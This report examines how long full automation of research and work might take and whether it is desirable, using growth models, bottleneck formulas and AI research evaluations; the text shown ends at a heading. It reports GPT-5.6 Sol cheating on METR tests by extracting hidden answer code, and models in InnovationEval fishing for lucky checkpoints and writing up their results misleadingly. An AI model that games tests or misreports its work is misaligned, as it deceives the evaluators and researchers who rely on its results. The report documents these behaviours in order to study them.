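# Automating all research and all work: how long it would take and whether it is desirable

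## What "automating everything" means

Full automation means that machines can do every task in the economy at least as well and as cheaply as people. Some artificial intelligence (AI) companies now name it, or a large part of it, as their goal. Writers disagree about how long it would take and whether it is desirable. Research is especially important to both disputes because machines that could do all of it might speed up everything else, including their own improvement.

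If AI could do 99 percent of what scientific progress requires, progress could still go only as fast as people did the remaining 1 percent. For example, AI might propose experiments without being able to run them, or run them without being able to get a regulator's clearance. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, raised this objection to his own work in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021). He had written a series of essays arguing that AI could dramatically accelerate science and technology within this century, and he thought the gap between automating almost everything and automating everything was the weakest point in the series.

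The gap also affects the forecasts the series relied on. Surveys asked experts when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The experts may have pictured something slightly weaker, such as an AI with a human's intellect that people don't instinctively trust with key tasks. Even an AI that could do everything might have to wait for experiments to finish.

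Karnofsky conceded nearly all of this but replied that extreme automation need not reach the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to develop ever more efficient computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that build more computers where energy and metal are abundant. Each would supply the others, and energy, materials and computing power could grow explosively.

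The reply shortens the list of activities, but each one still has to run with almost no people. Mining and manufacturing are physical industries, and each has its own last 1 percent to automate. Karnofsky admitted that he had not spelled out how each step could avoid human bottlenecks. He was confident that the argument would survive closer study, partly because the list was short and partly because of conversations with informed people, which he called less satisfying than a detailed account.

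OpenAI expects the same problem in its own laboratories. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

How much the last 1 percent of work limits progress depends on whether it is 1 percent of the tasks or of the time. *AI's most important number has never been measured* points out that under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, work can speed up at most tenfold if a tenth of it is human and cannot be hurried. By the same rule, 1 percent of the time would still allow a hundredfold speedup. The last 1 percent of tasks is a greater obstacle if those tasks are few but long, as clinical trials are. Unautomated tasks can also limit growth eventually without slowing it much at first. In a simulation in *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*,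 automation stops for good at 99 percent of tasks, and peak growth of world output falls only from 85 to 81 percent a year, although the unautomated tasks determine the growth rate in the long run. Growth rates like these have no precedent, so the small difference between them is more informative than either number.

### Tasks, occupations and essential steps

A task is one unit of work, such as drafting a paper or running an assay (a laboratory test that measures a substance or its effects). Occupations and research projects are bundles of tasks. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, discussed the difference in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Erdil said that booking flights and hotels takes up only a small part of a travel agent's time, so software that books flights does not replace the agent. Patel objected that the other things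 people do on a computer are made up of steps like booking a flight. Erdil replied that each step may be simple, but putting them together is hard. Much of the disagreement about dates depends on whether an occupation is little more than a list of its tasks. If it is, progress on single tasks is a good guide to when the occupation will be automated.

Most studies of automation use O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, which describes each occupation by a set of tasks. Its descriptions of research tasks are very broad, a problem raised in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. For example, the first task listed for computer scientists in research is to analyse problems and develop solutions that involve hardware and software, which could cover most of a career. A figure such as "99 percent of tasks" therefore means little unless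 we know how finely the work has been divided.

The OECD's *Glossary, annexes and complementary material* defines research and development (R&D) as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to devise new applications of it. Under the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), an activity counts as R&D only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Writing a grant application or safely disposing of a toxic sample would probably not qualify on its own, but a laboratory could not stay open for long without both. Automating all research therefore has to include this supporting work as well as choosing questions, running experiments and judging results.

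How much one missing task limits the value of the rest depends on the elasticity of substitution, which economists write as sigma. It measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. When the price of one input rises 1 percent relative to another, buyers change the ratio in which they use the two by about sigma percent. Two brands of flour have a high elasticity, since a baker who runs out of one can use the other. Mixing and baking have an elasticity close to zero, because a bakery that buys ten new mixers but keeps its one old oven can still sell only as many loaves as the oven can bake.

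When sigma is below 1, every task is essential. Output falls to zero if any task is missing, and if one task stays fixed, output has a ceiling no matter how much the others grow. An essential task that stays slow or scarce is called a weak link, or bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for the pair that matters most in AI research, which is researchers' ideas and the computing power to test them.

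### Four finishing lines

People who give a date for "full automation" may have any of four states in mind:

1. Machines can do every research task. OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a partial version for a single field, since the researcher would work under human supervision.
2. Machines can do every task that a person does at a computer. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, calls this the full automation of remote work.
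3. Machines can do every task, including physical ones. The survey wording that Karnofsky quoted describes this state.
4. Machines actually do all of these tasks. This is complete adoption, and it depends on law, cost and taste as well as on what machines can do.

AI research is probably the easiest item on the list to automate, because most of the work happens on computers. Biology research is harder because somebody has to handle the cells. Epoch AI looked at 12 research occupations and concluded that a machine able to do a researcher's whole job could also do most other jobs, so a large part of ordinary work would be automated first.

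Automating most work is also a considerably lower bar than automating all of it. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares forecasts for the automation of *most* purely cognitive labour, despite the "all" in its title. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder, which is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach that point while its engineers were still doing useful work. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, gave mid 2028 as the median date. Erdil told Patel that a machine able to do "literally everything" remotely might arrive around 2045. The seventeen-year gap arises partly because the two men disagree about AI and partly because they are forecasting different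 events, and nobody can tell how much each contributes without asking both men about the same event.

People may never adopt AI for everything it can do. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* recounts that state bar associations threatened the start-up DoNotPay with criminal charges when it planned to use the language model GPT-4 to feed a lawyer live instructions in court. Expensive buildings still hire doormen, though automatic doors are common. The fourth line is the relevant one for economic growth, because growth depends on what people deploy. Someone who worries that a very capable AI could escape human control may care about when the capability exists, even if no one has put it to work.

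### The medical scientist

O\*NET lists 14 tasks for medical scientists, who study diseases and develop treatments. Epoch AI found that six of them (43 percent) need only abstract reasoning, meaning language, logic, mathematics or code. These six are standardising drug dosages, teaching, writing articles, writing grant applications, working out health standards with officials and industry, and advising physicians and other researchers. Their share is still 40 percent when tasks are weighted by O\*NET's importance scores, but they include only one of the five most important tasks.

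These labels are guesses, as Epoch AI says, and some tasks could have been given the opposite label. For example, standardising dosages counts as pure reasoning even though it depends on measurements that somebody has to make, while planning and directing studies does not, though much of it happens at a desk. The labels also date from the time of GPT-4.5, an early 2025 model, and AI agents have since become much better at long computer tasks.

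A machine that can do everything a person does at a computer could take over the six tasks in the laboratory and the computer-based parts of several others, such as designing a study and analysing the results. People would still prepare the tissue samples, handle the toxic materials and load the electron microscope. The laboratory would therefore still have technicians, even though its automation would be complete by the second finishing line.

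Reaching the physical line means automating bench work, which consists of a very large number of separate protocols, the step-by-step recipes for laboratory procedures. Carroll (2026), in *For automation the wet lab has an incredibly long tail*, expects protocols to be automated one at a time, starting with those most worth the effort, and thinks AI will speed up this process without changing its nature. If so, rare procedures will be automated last, and new research may need them more often than routine testing does. A robot with hands as versatile as a technician's would avoid this pattern, since it would not need separate engineering for every protocol. In medical science, then, automating "every research task" is about as far away as automating "every task including physical ones", whereas all research on training language models could be automated with hardly any robots.

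Even a machine that could do all 14 tasks would spend much of its time waiting. Blekhman argues in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that the main bottlenecks in biomedical science are physical, institutional and human. Getting a grant funded, for example, takes 12 to 18 months. A machine that writes the application in a minute saves the applicant some weeks of work but doesn't change the funder's schedule.

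### Slow or fast, welcome or not

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, sorts opinions by how large and rapid they expect the effect on work to be and by whether workers gain or lose from it. For full automation the second axis has to be wider, because a person can expect workers to lose their wages and still welcome the outcome for the sake of new medicines. With desirability on that axis, the four corners each have a holder:

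- Fast and desirable: OpenAI is working towards its automated researcher for 2028 and believes that it would improve human welfare if people stay in control of it.
- Fast and undesirable: the office of US senator Bernie Sanders fears that AI could replace nearly 100 million jobs within ten years, in a report that Tawil cites.
- Slow and desirable: the founders of Mechanize put the automation of all remote work about two decades away and look forward to it.
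- Slow and undesirable: the economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Tawil counts among those who expect change over decades, would rather have AI that makes workers' skills more valuable.

Few people fit exactly in one corner of this map. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson write in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026) that automation is neither immoral nor intrinsically undesirable. But they think the core tasks of teachers, health workers and craftspeople are ill-suited to full automation "at least at present", and they object that firms neglect AI that would work alongside such people. Tawil puts Acemoglu among the patient and his co-author Autor among the excited, which suggests how much the map leaves out. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself, and that its reasons for building automated researchers do not make rapid self-improvement a goal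 to pursue.

The Mechanize founders are the clearest evidence that the two axes are independent. In April 2025 Erdil gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work and only a 30 percent chance that it would come within ten, which made him one of the slower forecasters in the field. That October he and his co-founders published *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), which calls full automation inevitable and desirable and ends with an invitation to apply for a job at the company. They have a commercial interest in that view, but it does not contradict Erdil's forecast. The founders' timelines may be out of date, since FutureSearch found that every forecaster in its comparison who revised an estimate between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. If the founders did the same, they could still hold the same view of whether full automation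 is desirable.

Whether automation is desirable depends partly on when it arrives. Acemoglu and colleagues expect automation to hurt workers more if it comes rapidly, so a person who would dread full automation in four years might welcome it in forty. This report therefore covers timing before desirability. It starts with what AI can do in research today, which shows which tasks are left. It then covers how much those tasks hold back progress, the delays that even a capable machine meets, and whether AI that improves AI would shorten the wait, followed by a range of dates. The discussion of desirability weighs the gains against what people could lose in income, in power and in the practice of research itself. The last topic is how fast to go, including the Mechanize founders' doubt about whether a society gets to choose.

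## Measuring how much research AI can do now

AI agents can do most of the engineering in an AI research project, such as writing code, running experiments and repairing a crashed server. They are much worse at deciding which experiments are worth running and when to give up on an idea. (An agent is an AI model that uses software tools and works through many steps without a person directing each one.)

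Researchers measure AI's ability to do research in three ways. Tests on isolated tasks are easy to run and objective, but someone has already chosen the problem and how to score it. End-to-end projects leave more of those choices to the agent, but an expert can need days to grade one, so the samples are very small. Records from inside AI companies describe real work, but the companies mostly choose what to publish. Nearly all of this evidence concerns research on AI itself, so it is weak evidence of how much AI can do in the laboratory sciences.

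### Isolated tasks and the time horizon

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed quality in as few steps as possible. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave this task to AI agents. The baseline was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest to train an image classifier in as little time as possible. Fable 5 beat the fastest known solution, which took 1.98 seconds, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not.

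Scores like these are hard to translate into human research effort. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out that most such tests report no human score, or only what people managed in 8 or 40 hours.

METR's own measure, the time horizon, does use human effort as its unit. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times people on each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. For a task of length t and a model with horizon h, the curve has the form

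P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If β is 1, a model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds on 91 percent of one-hour tasks and 9 percent of hundred-hour tasks. The ten hours is the time a person would need, and the model may finish much sooner.

METR's original graph showed the horizon of the leading models doubling about every four months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the trend has continued. It puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

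Long horizons are difficult to measure because METR has had few tasks that are long enough. Only five of its 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports. With so little data at the long end, a few odd results can move the whole estimate, and Sol produced many. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with such attempts:

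| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this would put Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. But the rule can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success measures the wrong ability, and discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR regards none of the three resulting scores as robust. It relied on other test scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was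 not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research.

The time-horizon scale has problems even when nobody cheats. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes early progress on the graph look more impressive than it was, but the leading models are now well past the range where difficulty barely changes. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of its own peers. If those people were unusually fast or slow, every horizon would be wrong.

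In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Some require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored them and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon of a working week therefore doesn't mean that a model can do every week of a researcher's work.

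### End-to-end projects

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether AI can invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper. That paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. (Post-training refines a model that has already learned from a large body of text.) Each model could use up to 3,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of running one AI chip for 3,000 hours. Neither had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each had to think of an idea, implement it, analyse the results, and keep going until it succeeded or gave up.

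Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching SDPO. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar elapsed time and counted only the part of the method that was within the rules, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

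The models' own write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method more likely to look good by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model during training). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or that other people had thought of them first. A laboratory that used such agents would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time they saved.

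GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, an advantage that spoiled the test. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its account, though it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of these attempts matched the original score, so the models had trouble carrying out the right idea as well as finding it.

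InnovationEval has so far used only one paper, and that paper was a success. Most ideas that human researchers try don't lead to a method worth publishing, so a model could fall well short of SDPO and still do as well as a typical researcher with the same budget.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents more freedom. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 to write its own paper on each. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data a model receives in use has drifted from its training data. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers graded the results as they would a conference submission.

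Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem without help. Its first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but it rejected them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the persona project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, it discarded six approaches within 14 hours, tried no new ones in the remaining 110 hours, and argued that no good detector of the intended kind could exist.

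Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures: poor judgement of what is publishable, uncreative responses to problems in the design, reluctance to start again, poor use of time and money, and forgetting instructions. More resources would probably not have helped much, because both runs used less than half of the $3,000. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, although Sol ran out of money in just over two days.

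Unlike the models in InnovationEval, the agent did not make its results look better than they were. It began with ambitious claims and withdrew them when the evidence contradicted them. This may be because the models in InnovationEval had to raise a score, whereas a paper can honestly report that nothing worked.

This study has several limitations. It covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading and had already settled on their own answers. Some of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. That limit may also have lowered Fable 5's score on InnovationEval, though the model still did well in the speedruns.

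Anonymous peer review would remove the graders' bias, but it is a noisy test. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that were accepted.

Opus 4.8 is no longer among the best models. Radar Digital's more recent *FrontierML* (2026) tested five models on 25 open problems in machine learning, with 12 hours for each problem. The scoring criteria were hidden, so the agents had to work out for themselves how to measure progress. No model reached the high-performance level on any problem. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with an average score of 0.523. Twelve hours is short for research, but the result suggests that open research problems are still difficult for newer models.

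### What AI companies report about their own research

OpenAI announced in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI didn't mention this in its 81-page system card, the document that describes a model's testing. Anthropic argued in June that its models were starting to contribute to their own improvement. Part of its evidence was Claude's rising success rate in open-ended coding sessions, but a language model had judged which sessions were successful.

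Anthropic also reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. This overstates the gain in research, because people now write code they would not have bothered with before, and code is only part of the job. Thomas Kwa of METR estimates from the same figure that coding agents more than double the output of individual researchers at Anthropic, under standard economic assumptions. Employees' own estimates can overstate the gain too. METR's May 2026 survey asked separately about speed, meaning how long tasks take, and value, meaning what a team or its leaders would care about. Someone who uses AI to make ten charts in the time one used to take is working much faster, but the team may have needed only one.

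Outsiders have had little evidence for checking such figures. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases". METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 is an exception because it drew on a lot of internal information. According to Newsroom America, the heavily redacted assessment found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. This is a stronger claim than Kwa's, because progress also depends on computing power and on how well researchers choose their projects.

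METR also ran a randomised pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which people used either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make the same training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the models were assigned at random, the difference can't be explained by better researchers choosing better tools. But the pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show how much AI helps compared with no AI. The speed-up could also be smaller in work where people first have to decide what to measure, since a script's running time is easy to measure.

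These reports are consistent with the failures in end-to-end projects, because a person who chooses the question and notices when an experiment is unproductive supplies much of what the agents in those projects lacked. METR's (2026) assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer Anthropic model, fits the same pattern. METR judged the model substantially better at tasks with a checkable answer but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

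### Mathematics and the value of a reliable check

AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

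The same generation of models did well here and badly at writing a conference paper, largely because a computer can check a proof. The Riemann proof is written in Lean, a language in which software verifies every step. Automatic checking helps in training, because developers can let a model attempt many problems and reinforce whatever leads to a correct solution. It also helps when the model is in use, because an agent can try thousands of approaches without a person reading the failures, and can detect a mistake before building on it.

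There is no such check on the choice of a research direction. It may take months to learn whether the choice was good, and experts may still disagree. If AI is better at judging research than at doing it, developers could train agents against AI reviewers. The study by Kirgis and colleagues gives some evidence that this might be the case. Its AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts and never recommended acceptance in the agent's own rounds of review. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* also casts doubt on AI reviewers, because it shows that small changes in how researchers set up the test can produce very different verdicts on the same question.

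Automatic checks can also be flawed or incomplete. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in METR's tests, so a high score did not always mean it had solved the problem. A proof checker is much harder to exploit, but it confirms only that a theorem is true, and people still have to decide whether the theorem was worth proving.

Checking may not explain the whole difference between fields. In an August 2026 discussion of discovery rates, METR suggests that developers may spend more on training models for some fields, and that some problems may suit AI better for other reasons. Companies may also keep discoveries about AI secret, while mathematics has public lists of open problems that make progress easier to see. Progress in mathematics would therefore look faster than in AI research even if both were moving at the same speed. But secrecy can't explain why agents failed in direct tests by Epoch AI and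 by Kirgis and colleagues.

### Ordinary jobs or research first?

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett predicted that AI would automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it could take over research. They argued that research requires physical work, complex projects carried out over long periods, and coordination with other people. They also thought companies would have more reason to automate ordinary work, because the US economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research and development. They expected science to accelerate greatly only after AI had mastered "the messy and complex demands of real-world work".

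Erdil and Barnett were right about what makes research hard. Much as they expected, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had good first ideas but failed at managing a six-day project. Ordinary software work has also turned out to be easier than research. In an earlier experiment by some of the same team, a similar agent built and released an iPhone app by itself.

Erdil and Barnett expected disruption first and breakthroughs later, and that order has not held up as well. Mathematics has accelerated enormously while people still do most ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for an employee. The six included the two models in the title, which lead Epoch AI's index of general capability. Epoch AI is a research group, so its tasks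 are not a fair sample of ordinary jobs. Erdil and Barnett could reply that mathematics consists almost entirely of abstract reasoning, which they thought would be easiest for AI. But then a field can make great advances long before AI can do everything its researchers do, and the order they expected left little room for that.

Erdil and Barnett's prediction is still open, since AI has not fully taken over either research or a large share of ordinary jobs. My reading of the record differs by field. They look wrong about mathematics but could easily be right about medicine, where somebody still has to run the trials.

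### A checklist for claims of automated research

- **Who chose the question?** Beating a known record is a smaller achievement than finding a problem worth working on.
- **Who or what checked the answer?** A proof checker deserves more trust than a test the model could exploit, or than another language model's opinion.
- **Had the model seen the answer?** GPT-6 Astra's score on InnovationEval owed a lot to a paper it probably remembered.
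- **How many attempts failed?** One accepted paper means little if the developer submitted fifty.
- **What did people do along the way?** Choosing between drafts or stopping a hopeless experiment may be the hardest part of the project.
- **What does the number count?** Lines of code, hours saved and the pace of discovery can differ by a large factor.

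## Calculating what the unautomated tasks hold back

By one standard calculation, machines that did half of all paid human work instantly and without limit would make the economy only about 19 percent larger. With a different value for sigma, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the same calculation makes the economy more than three times as large.

### The weak-link formula

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treated AI as the latest stage of at least 200 years of automation. In their model, the economy's output combines many tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do a growing fraction. Sigma is below 1, so every task is essential.

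The model builds on the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries whose productivity grows fast, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while services that improve slowly take up more of it. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. When machines make food cheap, people spend most of the savings on other things, including some that are still expensive to produce.

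Automation therefore raises the share of income that goes to machines when they take over more tasks, and lowers it when the things they make become cheaper. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year until people have almost nothing left to do. Growth still settles at about 2 percent a year, because it is limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve", and workers still earn about two thirds of all income, because their few remaining tasks are essential and expensive.

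In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume that machines keep getting better at the tasks they already do. They also calculate what happens if machines become infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changes.

To follow the derivation, divide all tasks into two groups. F is the output of the tasks that AI speeds up, and R is the output of the rest. Total output Y is

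Y^ρ = f·F^ρ + r·R^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and f and r are fixed weights. When sigma is below 1, ρ is negative. At a sigma of 0.5, for example, ρ is −1. If the two groups have equal weights and both start at 1, a tenfold increase in F raises Y to 1.82 and a hundredfold increase raises it to 1.98. No increase in F can take Y past 2.

In a competitive market, each group's share of total costs equals its share of the right-hand side of the equation. If the tasks in F have a cost share of s, then

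f·F^ρ = s·Y^ρ and r·R^ρ = (1 − s)·Y^ρ

Now let F grow without limit. Because ρ is negative, F^ρ shrinks to zero and only the second term is left. The new output, Y′, is given by

Y′^ρ = (1 − s)·Y^ρ

Dividing by Y^ρ and taking the root gives the weak-link formula:

Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The gain is larger if the automated tasks used to cost a lot and if they can easily substitute for the others. At a sigma of 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. As sigma approaches 1, the exponent and the gain grow without limit.

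### From software to all cognitive work

Software makes up about 2 percent of US output. If AI did everything the software industry does, infinitely well, output would rise by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2 percent, at a sigma of 0.5, and by less than 1 percent at a sigma of 0.3. The 2 percent share probably leaves out a lot of software work, since many programmers work for banks, shops and other companies outside the industry. But doubling the share would only roughly double the gain.

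Cognitive work makes up a much larger share of costs. Workers receive about two thirds of US output as pay, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for tasks that a remote worker could do at a computer. The cost share s is therefore one third, and 1/(1 − s) is 1.5. With a sigma of 0.3, the exponent is 0.43 and output rises by 19 percent. (The March 2026 draft gives 18 percent.) With a sigma of 0.75, the exponent is 3 and output rises to 3.4 times its original level.

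| Tasks done without limit | Sigma 0.3 | Sigma 0.5 | Sigma 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent of costs (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third of costs (cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of costs | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95 percent of costs | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The formula holds the other tasks fixed, so it assumes that the displaced office workers do nothing. Many of them would look for other work. If they doubled the labour in the remaining human tasks, the same equation would give a gain of about 48 percent at a sigma of 0.3, instead of 19 percent. Retraining takes time, for example for an accountant to become an electrician, so the lower figure is closer to the immediate effect.

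### If people keep 5 percent of the tasks

Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably still do for several decades, such as running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Suppose tasks like these make up 5 percent of the total and machines never learn to do them. Doing unlimited amounts of the other 95 percent would then multiply output by 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 3.6 when σ is 0.3.

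After that, the economy could grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining 5 percent. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5 percent a year, so output would rise by only about 65 percent in a century. Moving everyone into the remaining tasks would raise the limit on output but not remove it. If machines could also do the last 5 percent, the limit would disappear and growth in the model would explode.

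Growth could still be very fast before output reaches the ceiling. If output rose 3.6-fold over 20 years, it would grow by 6.6 percent a year, about three times the usual growth rate of the US economy.

### Research has the same problem

The formula works for research too, with discoveries in place of goods. If AI could do an unlimited amount of the work that makes up half of research costs, research would go twice as fast at a sigma of 0.5 and about 1.35 times as fast at 0.3.

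Aghion and colleagues show that if ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, automating a batch of research tasks once speeds up research without raising the long-run growth rate. Growth stays higher if automation continues, because the same number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If machines did every research task, the paper's equations would give infinite income in a finite time. No real economy could do that, but the result shows how much growth depends on the last few tasks.

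Benjamin Jones, one of the three authors, later studied a laboratory that can spend a fixed budget however it likes, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). The exponent in this version is 1/(1 − σ) instead of σ/(1 − σ), because when half of the work becomes free, the laboratory can spend twice as much on the other half. Automating half of research costs would then speed up research by a factor of 4 if σ is 0.5, or 2.7 if σ is 0.3. These higher figures depend on being able to hire more people who can do the remaining work.

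Labour makes up about two thirds of research spending in the US and other rich countries, and equipment, buildings and materials make up the rest. Using a sigma of 0.5, Benjamin Jones calculates how much faster research could go if machines became infinitely productive:

- If they took over none of the human tasks, research would go 2.25 times as fast.
- If they took over a quarter of the human tasks, it would go 4 times as fast.
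- If they took over 90 percent of the human tasks, it would go 225 times as fast.

In this model, a tenfold speed-up is impossible until machines take over about half of the human tasks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written about "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Even an unlimited number of these geniuses would not speed up a field tenfold if more than half of its human tasks could not be done in a data centre.

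The figure of 225 depends on the generous assumptions that the laboratory can hire 15 times as much labour for the last tenth of the human tasks and that all equipment, including microscopes and particle accelerators, becomes infinitely productive. If AI improved only half of the equipment, measured by cost, the same formula would give 18.

The results also differ a lot between fields. Benjamin Jones expects that a superintelligent AI could speed up pure mathematics enormously, because nearly all of the work is thinking, but might speed up drug development only modestly. The wave of AI proofs in 2026 fits his prediction about mathematics.

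AI research is harder to place. Suppose that the decisions AI agents still make badly, such as which experiments to run, account for a tenth of a project's cost. At a sigma of 0.5, unlimited amounts of all the other work would make research 10 times as fast if the same people made those decisions, or 100 times as fast if the laboratory could hire ten times as many people to make them. Both figures ignore limits on computing power.

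Advances in research then have to be put to use in the rest of the economy, which has weak links of its own. Benjamin Jones calls this a "double bottleneck". If AI made solar cells improve ten times faster but did nothing for home care, solar power would become very cheap and people would spend a smaller share of their income on it, so overall growth would depend more and more on home care.

### The evidence that sigma is below 1

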